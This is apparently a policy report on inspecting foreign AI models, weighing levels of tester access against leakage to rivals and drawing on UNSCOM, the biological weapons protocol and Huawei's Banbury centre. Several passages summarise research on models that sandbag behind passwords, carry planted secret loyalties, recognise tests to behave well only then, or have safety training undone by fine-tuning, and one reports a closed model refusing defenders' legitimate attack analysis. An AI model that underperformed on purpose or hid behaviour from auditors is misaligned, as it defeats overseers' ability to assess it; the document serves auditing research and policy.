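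A strict limit would also keep useful tools from defenders. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model refused because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Just Security recounts. A test that counted only what attackers could do with GLM-5.2 would have missed this benefit. Weighing this benefit against the risk of attacks is a policy question, and a hospital and an intelligence agency might answer it differently.

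The other proposal, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, was written for Just Security by a former State Department official and is more openly directed at China. The United States would test Chinese models with its allies and publish the results. NIST would then write standards with American developers, and the Commerce Department could use the findings to restrict which Chinese models American companies may host. The former official expects joint tests to make such restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism.

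Joint tests would strengthen the evidence, but they would do less to make the threshold for passing acceptable abroad, because the proposed standards would also measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The author says any model that met the standards would count as safe, wherever it came from, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close. A Chinese reader could accept every measurement and still conclude that American developers had helped write rules that their competitors were bound to fail.

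NIST cannot make its standards binding, but they can become so in stages. For example, its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition in defence contracts. Cloud companies and large customers could adopt an AI standard first, and federal purchasing rules could then include it. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade does not cover government purchasing specifications, which come under a separate agreement that China has not joined.

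The Commerce Department has two precedents for a wider restriction. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. The software's quality made no difference. If the department treated Moonshot the same way, Kimi K3 could pass every safety test and still be banned. The other precedent, a 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, defined a category of technology and restricted it by origin. For AI, the author would use test results to decide which models and uses such a rule should cover.

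Either kind of restriction would bind companies under American jurisdiction but would not establish that a model breaches an international standard. A Brazilian company could still download the same weights and run them on its own computers, but if it used the model through an American cloud provider, it might have to find another host.

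## What an inspector learns at each level of access

Whoever runs a safety test needs some access to the model, from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights and the records of how the developer trained it. Deeper access lets a tester answer more safety questions, but it also exposes more that a rival could take. Some kinds of access reveal a lot about safety while exposing little, and others do the opposite.

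### The 2024 case against black-box audits

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked almost entirely with black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss rare failures such as backdoors. If they see only outputs, they also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

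Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity reflects the user's politics. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adjusting its answers than any number of matching replies.

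While lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says it carries fewer risks than deeper access, but does not settle when an auditor needs more.

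The terms for these levels of access are still unsettled. Casper and colleagues separate training data, code and training settings from white-box access and call them "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts all the training data and settings as part of white-box access. Two governments could therefore agree to "white-box access" in a negotiated text when one means the weights and the other also means the training data and settings.

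The EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap, since it asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests black-box access for minor updates, some internal information for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps. It also describes what could leak in each case.

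### The service, with and without its safeguards

An inspector needs only an ordinary account to find out what the public can get from a model, including whether it refuses harmful requests and how easily a jailbreak gets around those refusals. A foreign government can often run these tests without the developer's cooperation, although American companies block some countries. A rival government gains only the model's answers, which any customer could collect.

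When a model refuses a request, however, the tester can't tell whether it was able to fulfill it. The public service also limits how many requests a tester can send, and it is available only after release. To learn how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed, a tester needs an early version with the outer filters off and, ideally, without the training that makes the model refuse. UK AISI and CAISI had the outer filters switched off when they compared American models with Kimi K3.

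This version is risky to share even though the weights stay with the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious tester could use it for a cyberattack, and that anyone who tests the filters learns what they miss. Sharing it between rivals also has a commercial cost, because a Chinese tester with unfiltered access to Anthropic's models could collect the hacking answers that a Chinese competitor cannot buy.

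*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, sensibly recommends giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will get. If evaluators with that advantage fail to draw out a dangerous ability, users will probably fail too.

### Written reasoning and output probabilities

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. When a model gets a virology question wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or held it back, but the reasoning may. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, comes from reading this reasoning. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test internal models with access to the models' reasoning.

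Visible reasoning only partly solves the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. IAPS also warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Visible reasoning would also give a rival better training material than answers alone.

Output probabilities help with rare events. A chat service shows only the word the model picked, not the probabilities of the other words in its vocabulary. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a one-word question with the harmful answer. A tester who asks 100 times will probably never see it, because

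(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A tester who sees only a model's responses needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester can get that rate from a single request.

The same numbers can reveal part of the model's design. In the last step of its calculation, the model multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, **h**, by a table of weights, *W*, to give each word in the vocabulary a score:

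**z** = *W***h**.

The vocabulary might contain 100,000 words while **h** contains only 8,000 numbers. The lists of scores can then differ in only 8,000 independent ways, however varied the questions are. A rival who collects somewhat more than 8,000 complete lists can count those ways and learn *d*, the width of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research that recovered details of this kind. The width is one engineering parameter among many, and knowing it is far from having a copy of the model. A developer can make the calculation much harder by returning probabilities only for the few words that a test needs.

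### Fine-tuning without seeing the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A developer can offer it as a service. The tester sends examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the tester then questions that copy. Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

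*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI and two partner organisations, used a contest between two teams to measure how much this access helps against sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The same team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, which is below the average of two and a half that coin tosses would give.

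Training access barely helped on that count. But when the team trained the models on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbaggers returned to full performance. The honest models' scores sometimes rose too, so the method could not reliably show which models had been holding back. A tester who only wants to measure the most a model can do doesn't need to know which ones were. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

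The method requires only that someone train the model and test it again, so a developer could allow it without releasing any weights. A rival could still adapt the model to its own purposes while the access lasted, and could learn which examples remove the safeguards most efficiently.

### The weights

With white-box access, a tester can measure and alter the model's internal activity. The tester can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says outside evaluators need this access because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. White-box access also shows most fully what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

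A rival who obtained the weights could run the model and read most of its architecture from the files. But a tester can analyse weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They add that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Sharing a small portion of the weights is probably harmless. Certain internal measurements, however, might let a rival reconstruct the weights, so an agreement that covers only the weights themselves could fail to protect them.

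The largest recent comparison found less benefit from looking inside a model than the 2024 paper suggests. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

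The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The white-box tools did less well. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on some of the harder ones they made little difference or lowered it. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%.

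These results do not show conclusively that black-box testing is better. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, and human specialists might do better. The best black-box tools also need controls that a public chat service may not offer, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's reply. A tester with only an ordinary chat account would get a result closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

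### Training data and engineering parameters

Weights show an inspector the trained model, but not where a behaviour came from or whether someone planted it. Training data can help with both, and can also show whether the developer trained on the test questions and whether a poor virology score is due to the developer removing virology papers. Charnock and colleagues describe several degrees of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics to a full breakdown of the data that evaluators can search under supervision.

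In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 to secretly favour one politician in narrow circumstances. None of the five black-box techniques exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician to ask about. When the auditor did know, the best technique exposed it in 17% of attempts.

Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations given the worst rating were plants. When about 3% was planted, one of the three given that rating was a plant. These numbers are tiny, but a single correct warning gives an investigator something to follow up. They did not try white-box tools, and they note that a more skilful attacker could disguise the data.

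*AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box testing alone seems insufficient for national security needs and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of training data. A government that plans to use a foreign model in its ministries has good reason to want both. But developers guard their training data most closely, because the data show how a company chooses, filters and generates its training material. A Chinese company that lets its own regulator sample such data might still refuse an American regulator.

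Few safety questions depend on engineering parameters. Training records could show whether a developer carried out a safety step it had described, or stayed within any legal limit on computing power. Otherwise, access to these parameters mainly saves the auditor time. Casper and colleagues note that finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and that an auditor who has the developer's settings can skip this work. The settings would also save a competitor this work, so the developer's own staff could run the fine-tuning for the auditor and keep the settings to themselves.

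Competition is making companies more secretive about data and architecture, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from competitors.

These experiments support giving testers deeper access than a public account provides, but they give little reason to hand over the weights. The gains came from better control over prompts, further training and reading the data. A developer could in principle provide all of this on its own premises, although a suspicious foreign tester would then need proof, perhaps from a secure enclave, that the developer was running the right model.

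### Access is not evidence

In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, NPR reported. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results of such access useful. An inspector with access to all of a model's weights and training records could still run a test that is irrelevant to the claim in dispute.

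In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, the set of science questions on which CAISI found Chinese and American models about equal. People often cite high GPQA scores as proof of general reasoning ability, which the questions do not measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) takes the same approach to safety evaluations, which she treats as scientific experiments.

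More access can make a result harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *Validating Claims About AI*, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each stage. In AuditBench, the honesty tool gave the investigator more access but led to a worse result.

The objection is sound, but black-box tests are not always enough. Some claims, such as that nobody planted a loyalty in the training data, cannot be adequately tested at lower levels of access. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on the claim first and then ask for the least access that can test it. A government that asks for weights before naming a safety question invites suspicion that it wants them for something else.

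### Open-weight models

A foreign tester of an open-weight model already has access to everything up to and including the weights. The sandbagging, AuditBench and secret-loyalty experiments all relied on this access. Researchers in Britain and America trained versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen without having to negotiate with either company.

Open weights also change the tester's task, because users can remove the safeguards. Testing the model as released therefore reveals little about what a determined user could do with it. Anyone who wants access to these models has it, so developers and outside evaluators could investigate this freely, but suitable testing is lacking. Only one of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed for the think tank RAND met all four of their proposed evaluation practices.

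The dispute over weights is therefore mainly about closed models, and the strongest of those are American. If the United States and China opened their companies' weights to each other's inspectors now, the United States would give up much more, because its testers can already download most of the leading Chinese models. That imbalance will shrink if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best weights private.

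Even open-weight developers mostly keep their training data and engineering details secret, so a demand for these would harm Moonshot or Z.ai roughly as much as OpenAI. Chinese companies that publish their weights therefore have more to fear from an audit of how they built a model than from an inspection of the model itself.

### What leaks through an ordinary account

Even black-box access gives away something of value, because a competitor can use the answers for distillation. The competitor sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers, with the reasoning if possible. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more probable. Just Security explains that the student acquires abilities at lower cost than training from scratch. The student is not a copy of the teacher, because its weights are different and it has little chance to learn what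 the questions never drew out.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made its own accusation in April, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing.

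On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk reported the allegation, which covers millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies described resellers that hide where requests come from and prompts that draw out hidden reasoning. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware.

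China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day as groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also accused the security agencies of intervening for private commercial interests (National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026).

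The American advisory also treats distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, gHale (2026) reports in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*. The two governments disagree about whether the companies used deception to get answers that the developers had restricted. Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply does not address the alleged false accounts, and the American totals do not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group said the two countries could take up the subject in later rounds of their AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

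A safety test can produce a lot of text. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack could use up to a billion tokens, but they would all concern one task, so a model trained on them would learn little else. A developer that fears distillation by a foreign tester can limit the range of questions as well as their number.

The American countermeasures could also distort honest tests. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, to make them less useful for training. A foreign institute that sends thousands of systematic questions through ordinary accounts might look like a distiller. It could then receive altered answers and unknowingly publish a wrong result. Even black-box testing of closed models therefore works better when the developer knows who the tester is.

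### The least access that answers each question

The table applies to a closed model whose developer is honest about which model it is running. The matches are judgements based on the research, and a particular test may need more access than the table shows.

| Safety question | Least access that can answer it | What a rival could take |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public get harmful help from the product? | Public service | Answers for distillation |
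| How dangerous would the model be if its safeguards failed? | Service with safeguards removed | Harmful answers that customers cannot get, and gaps in the filters |
| Did the model fail a task because it could not do it or because it held back? | Visible reasoning, plus fine-tuning if the reasoning is unclear | Worked solutions, which are better material for distillation |
| How likely is a rare harmful answer? | Output probabilities | Some details of the model's size and design |
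| Could further training bring out a hidden ability? | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Temporary use of a customised model, and ways to strip safeguards |
| Does the model's internal activity suggest that it recognises a test? | White-box analysis on the developer's servers | Measurements that might help to reconstruct weights |
| What could someone do with a stolen copy? | White-box analysis and unrestricted fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The whole model, if the tester can copy the weights |
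| Did someone plant a hidden loyalty during training? | Training data, preferably with white-box analysis | Data sources and methods of selecting and generating data |
| Did the developer follow the training process it described? | Engineering parameters and training records | Design choices that would save a competitor failed experiments |

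## When inspection is suspected of serving another purpose

A government has good reason to ask for a foreign model's training data if it wants to know whether someone planted a hidden loyalty in the model. But a government that wants the data for its own companies can give the same reason, and the developer has to decide how to respond to a request that looks the same in both cases.

### The pretext argument and the reply to it

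The suspicion is that a government could adopt a safety rule to get a foreign company's weights, training data or engineering details, to which it otherwise has no lawful claim. The rule would entitle its officials to whatever they need to assess a model's risks. Few outsiders can judge what an assessment needs, so the officials could ask for almost anything. The company could refuse, but refusing would make the model look unsafe, and the government could then keep it off its market. The government would gain the secrets or weaken a competitor, even if it never believed the model was dangerous.

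This argument concerns only what a safety rule makes possible, so it doesn't require proof that a particular government is lying. Beijing seems to see American proposals this way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva said the Chinese delegates quickly turned the discussion from runaway AI to export controls. Yuyuantantian's demand that American companies accept third-party audits first reflects a similar distrust.

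This argument would excuse every developer from every inspection. A drug company could say the same about a foreign regulator that asks for trial data, and the regulator would still be right to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, but concludes that outside experts therefore need secure access to those details, since publication cannot supply the missing information. Voluntary disclosure has not supplied it in China. The Indian Express reported that a SemiAnalysis review of Chinese releases found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

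Chinese testers face the same obstacle with American models. The state-owned Global Times notes in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that independent researchers can examine closed models only to a limited extent because they lack access to the internal mechanisms. Most leading closed models are American. The pretext argument would therefore justify OpenAI in turning away Fangcun if it justified Moonshot in turning away American inspectors.

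The claim that a refusal makes a company look guilty is stronger, but it depends on what the inspectors asked for. Suppose that one company in ten has a dangerous model, and that such a company refuses inspection 90% of the time. If the inspectors ask for a copy of the weights, many honest companies will refuse too, say 60% of them. The chance that a company which refuses has a dangerous model is then

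(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

That is barely more than the 10% the inspectors started with. If they ask only for supervised use of the model, and 5% of honest companies refuse, the same calculation gives 67%. The numbers are invented, but in general a refusal is weak evidence about safety when an honest company would have had a lot to lose by agreeing.

### Eavesdropping on Iraq

The best-documented abuse of an inspection happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spying for the United States. The United States and UNSCOM answered that intrusive methods were necessary because Iraq was hiding weapons.

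Iraq was hiding weapons. According to a panel's review of the inspections, included in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had concealed until 1995.

The United States also used the inspections to listen to Iraq's security services. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept their coded radio traffic, at UNSCOM's request, to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts contained much else. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the part that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. They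 argued that Iraq was to blame for having the same people guard both. Press reports said the material had helped to choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. The White House denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow the regime, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

A second operation is less certain. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and its staff drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999), writing in The Washington Post, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them to pick up ordinary military communications. His sources, American officials and others who spoke anonymously, said UNSCOM's chairmen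 did not know about it. The intercepts covered subjects such as troop movements, which had no bearing on UNSCOM's work.

Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the relays were installed, did not believe the story. He pointed out that the stations stood in the open, and that Iraqi technicians kept taking them apart and would have noticed anything odd. American spokesmen neither confirmed nor denied it, but they stopped repeating an earlier assurance that no American on a UN team had been a US agent. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from the confirmed one because UNSCOM did not know about it and its purpose had nothing to do with disarmament.

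Iraq had already banned the inspections in 1998, but the revelations made it harder to restart them under UNSCOM. The panel recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, and that the monitoring system serve no purpose beyond the Security Council's resolutions. It also wanted fewer inspectors on loan from governments. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. Under the plan for its successor (UN Security Council, 2000), most inspectors would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government.

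Those reforms matter for AI because the safety concern that gave the United States its access to Iraq was real. The inspectors were mostly doing their job, and the United States collected extra information along the way. A Chinese developer could similarly believe that CAISI's interest in biological weapons was sincere and still worry about who else would read the transcripts.

### The American refusal of 2001

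Two years later the United States itself refused an inspection regime, for reasons that a Chinese AI company could repeat almost word for word. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1995 its members had been negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to some of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that his government could not support the text, even with changes.

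In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley objected mainly that the visits would not work. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory could make weapons, the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites, and a cheat could use an undeclared one.

Mahley also objected that visitors could learn trade secrets. The capacity of a company's equipment could reveal its market size, and the way the equipment was arranged could reveal an efficient production method. The protocol let companies shield such things from view, but Mahley argued that visitors might still infer them. If a company used those protections heavily, a competitor or hostile government could claim that it was hiding something, and the company could disprove the claim only by giving up the secrets.

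Three British academics answered within weeks. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) listed 11 reports on practice visits that governments had carried out since 1996 at vaccine plants, drug factories and biodefence laboratories. They wrote that these visits had shown minimal risk to commercial or military secrets. The protocol limited each country to seven random visits a year, each by at most four people for two days, while the US Food and Drug Administration alone made about 22,000 inspections a year.

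They also quoted Mahley's own earlier statements to rebut him. In September 2000 he told Congress that the United States had so far lost no sensitive national security or commercial information through inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a site cover sensitive equipment. He said he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology.

The practice visits are good evidence that a well-run inspection need not leak confidential information, but weaker evidence about a hostile one, because governments organised them at their own sites and had strong reasons to make them go smoothly. Mahley's fears remain untested because the protocol never took effect. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the text. The negotiations might have failed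 even with US support, because some other governments were insisting on an end to export controls on biotechnology.

The episode weakens any American claim that only a country with something to hide would object to inspectors. The United States itself objected while insisting that it supported the ban, and no one has shown that it was being untruthful.

### Russian and Chinese demands for source code

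Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into a working program. Anyone who reads it can look for backdoors and for mistakes that would let an attacker in. A foreign government that asks to read it may want to find either or both.

Russia requires source code reviews before it approves some foreign software for sensitive customers. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had agreed to reviews of products including firewalls. Symantec had stopped allowing them because it doubted that the testing laboratory was independent enough of the Russian state. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian contractor with military ties examine ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intrusions into its networks. The company said the review took place under its supervision at a site outside Russia and that no code left the premises. Former American officials feared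 that Russia would find flaws and save them for later use, but Reuters identified no attack that resulted from a review.

At the end of 2014, China's banking regulator issued rules that would have required suppliers of computer equipment to Chinese banks to hand over source code and build in access for officials. The United States, Europe and Japan protested, and China suspended the rules in April 2015. Later that year IBM let Chinese officials read some of its code in a secure room from which they could not remove it.

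Both governments are known to have made intrusive demands, and several companies complied. The suspicion that either government used what it read to attack anyone remains unproven. Both also had a real security reason to ask. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown American intelligence officers opening shipments of network equipment bound for foreign customers and planting surveillance tools inside.

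### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain tried to arrange a source-code review acceptable to both the government and Huawei, a Chinese company that was selling equipment to British telephone networks. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services.

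Britain and Huawei both had to approve the centre's new building. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that British security teams judged the building secure enough for sensitive work, and that Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, which supervised the centre, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

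The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and found serious defects. The law firm Skadden (2019) notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors, who had more access than most governments get, had looked for signs of sabotage and reported poor engineering.

The inspectors of Huawei's code also ran into a problem that AI inspectors would share. Fortune (2019) explains that Huawei could not prove the code it had submitted was the code running in its equipment. To check this, an inspector compiles the source code and compares the resulting program with the one in the product. Huawei's process did not reliably produce the same program from the same code, so finding no problems in the source code would not have shown that the product was free of them. A tester who examines a developer's weights likewise has to check whether customers are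 using those weights.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei made the expected progress on this problem in 2020, but the overall quality of its software did not improve. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined. Huawei therefore had some influence over what the inspectors saw, even though the arrangement was carefully designed.

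No public evidence shows that the centre leaked Huawei's code or that British intelligence exploited what it found there. But Huawei had some reason for concern. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also breaks into foreign systems. GCHQ has said that it sometimes keeps a software flaw secret when it judges that the intelligence value outweighs the benefit of fixing it. In 2014, Der Spiegel reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the US National Security Agency, GCHQ's closest ally, had broken into Huawei's servers and copied source code.

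In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*). The NCSC had concluded that new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from foreign chips, would make its future equipment too hard to vouch for. A Chinese AI company considering a similar offer would notice that ten years of openness had not secured Huawei's place in the market.

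### What governments can demand now

The European Union has the widest published powers over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. When it evaluates a model itself under Article 92, it may request access through the developer's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

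Article 78 limits what the Commission can do with the results. Officials must request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, including source code, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The article also lets the EU pass confidential information to regulators in other countries if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. A Chinese developer that trusted the EU would therefore want to know whether the EU had such an agreement with US regulators.

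China's main powers come from its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithms work. It must also give officials the technical help they need, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these duties apply to companies offering a service to the public in mainland China, but that regulators can use them to examine how the underlying model was trained.

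China has used its pre-launch review most heavily on its own companies. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Since then, the review has become more like registration. Companies spend most of their compliance time on political and social content.

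In the United States, the government's access to unreleased models depends mainly on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 briefly provided a firmer basis. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests and how they protected their weights. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to use this power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

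| Power | Reach over foreign developers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Fines and evaluations possible since August 2026; no evaluation appears to have become public |
| China's Interim Measures | Foreign companies that serve the mainland public; regulators can have other foreign services blocked | Routine for Chinese services |
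| US testing agreements | None without the developer's consent | Tests of American closed models |

A legal right to information from a foreign company may also conflict with the law of the company's home country. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission asked Moonshot for training records kept in Beijing, the Chinese government might be able to decide whether Moonshot could hand them over.

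Some Americans want inspectors to have more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that an independent evaluator work inside each frontier laboratory, with about the same access as an employee, including continuing access to the training process. Checks would begin when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators have no equivalent, because current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development.

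The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create verification independent of the laboratories. A commentary in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that the bill would start a profession of AI inspectors comparable to financial auditors.

A Chinese reader has an obvious reason to distrust Amodei's version. As Zhao notes, the essay pairs evaluators and a slower pace with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. The newspaper China Daily called the pacing proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But the proposal seems unlikely to be a pretext, because embedded evaluators would see the secrets of American companies first, and those companies compete fiercely with one another.

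### What trade law limits

WTO law already limits the information a government may demand when it checks whether a product meets a requirement. Article 5.2.3 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets the government ask only for what it needs to assess conformity and set fees. Article 5.2.4 requires it to keep information about foreign products as confidential as information about domestic ones, and to protect legitimate commercial interests.

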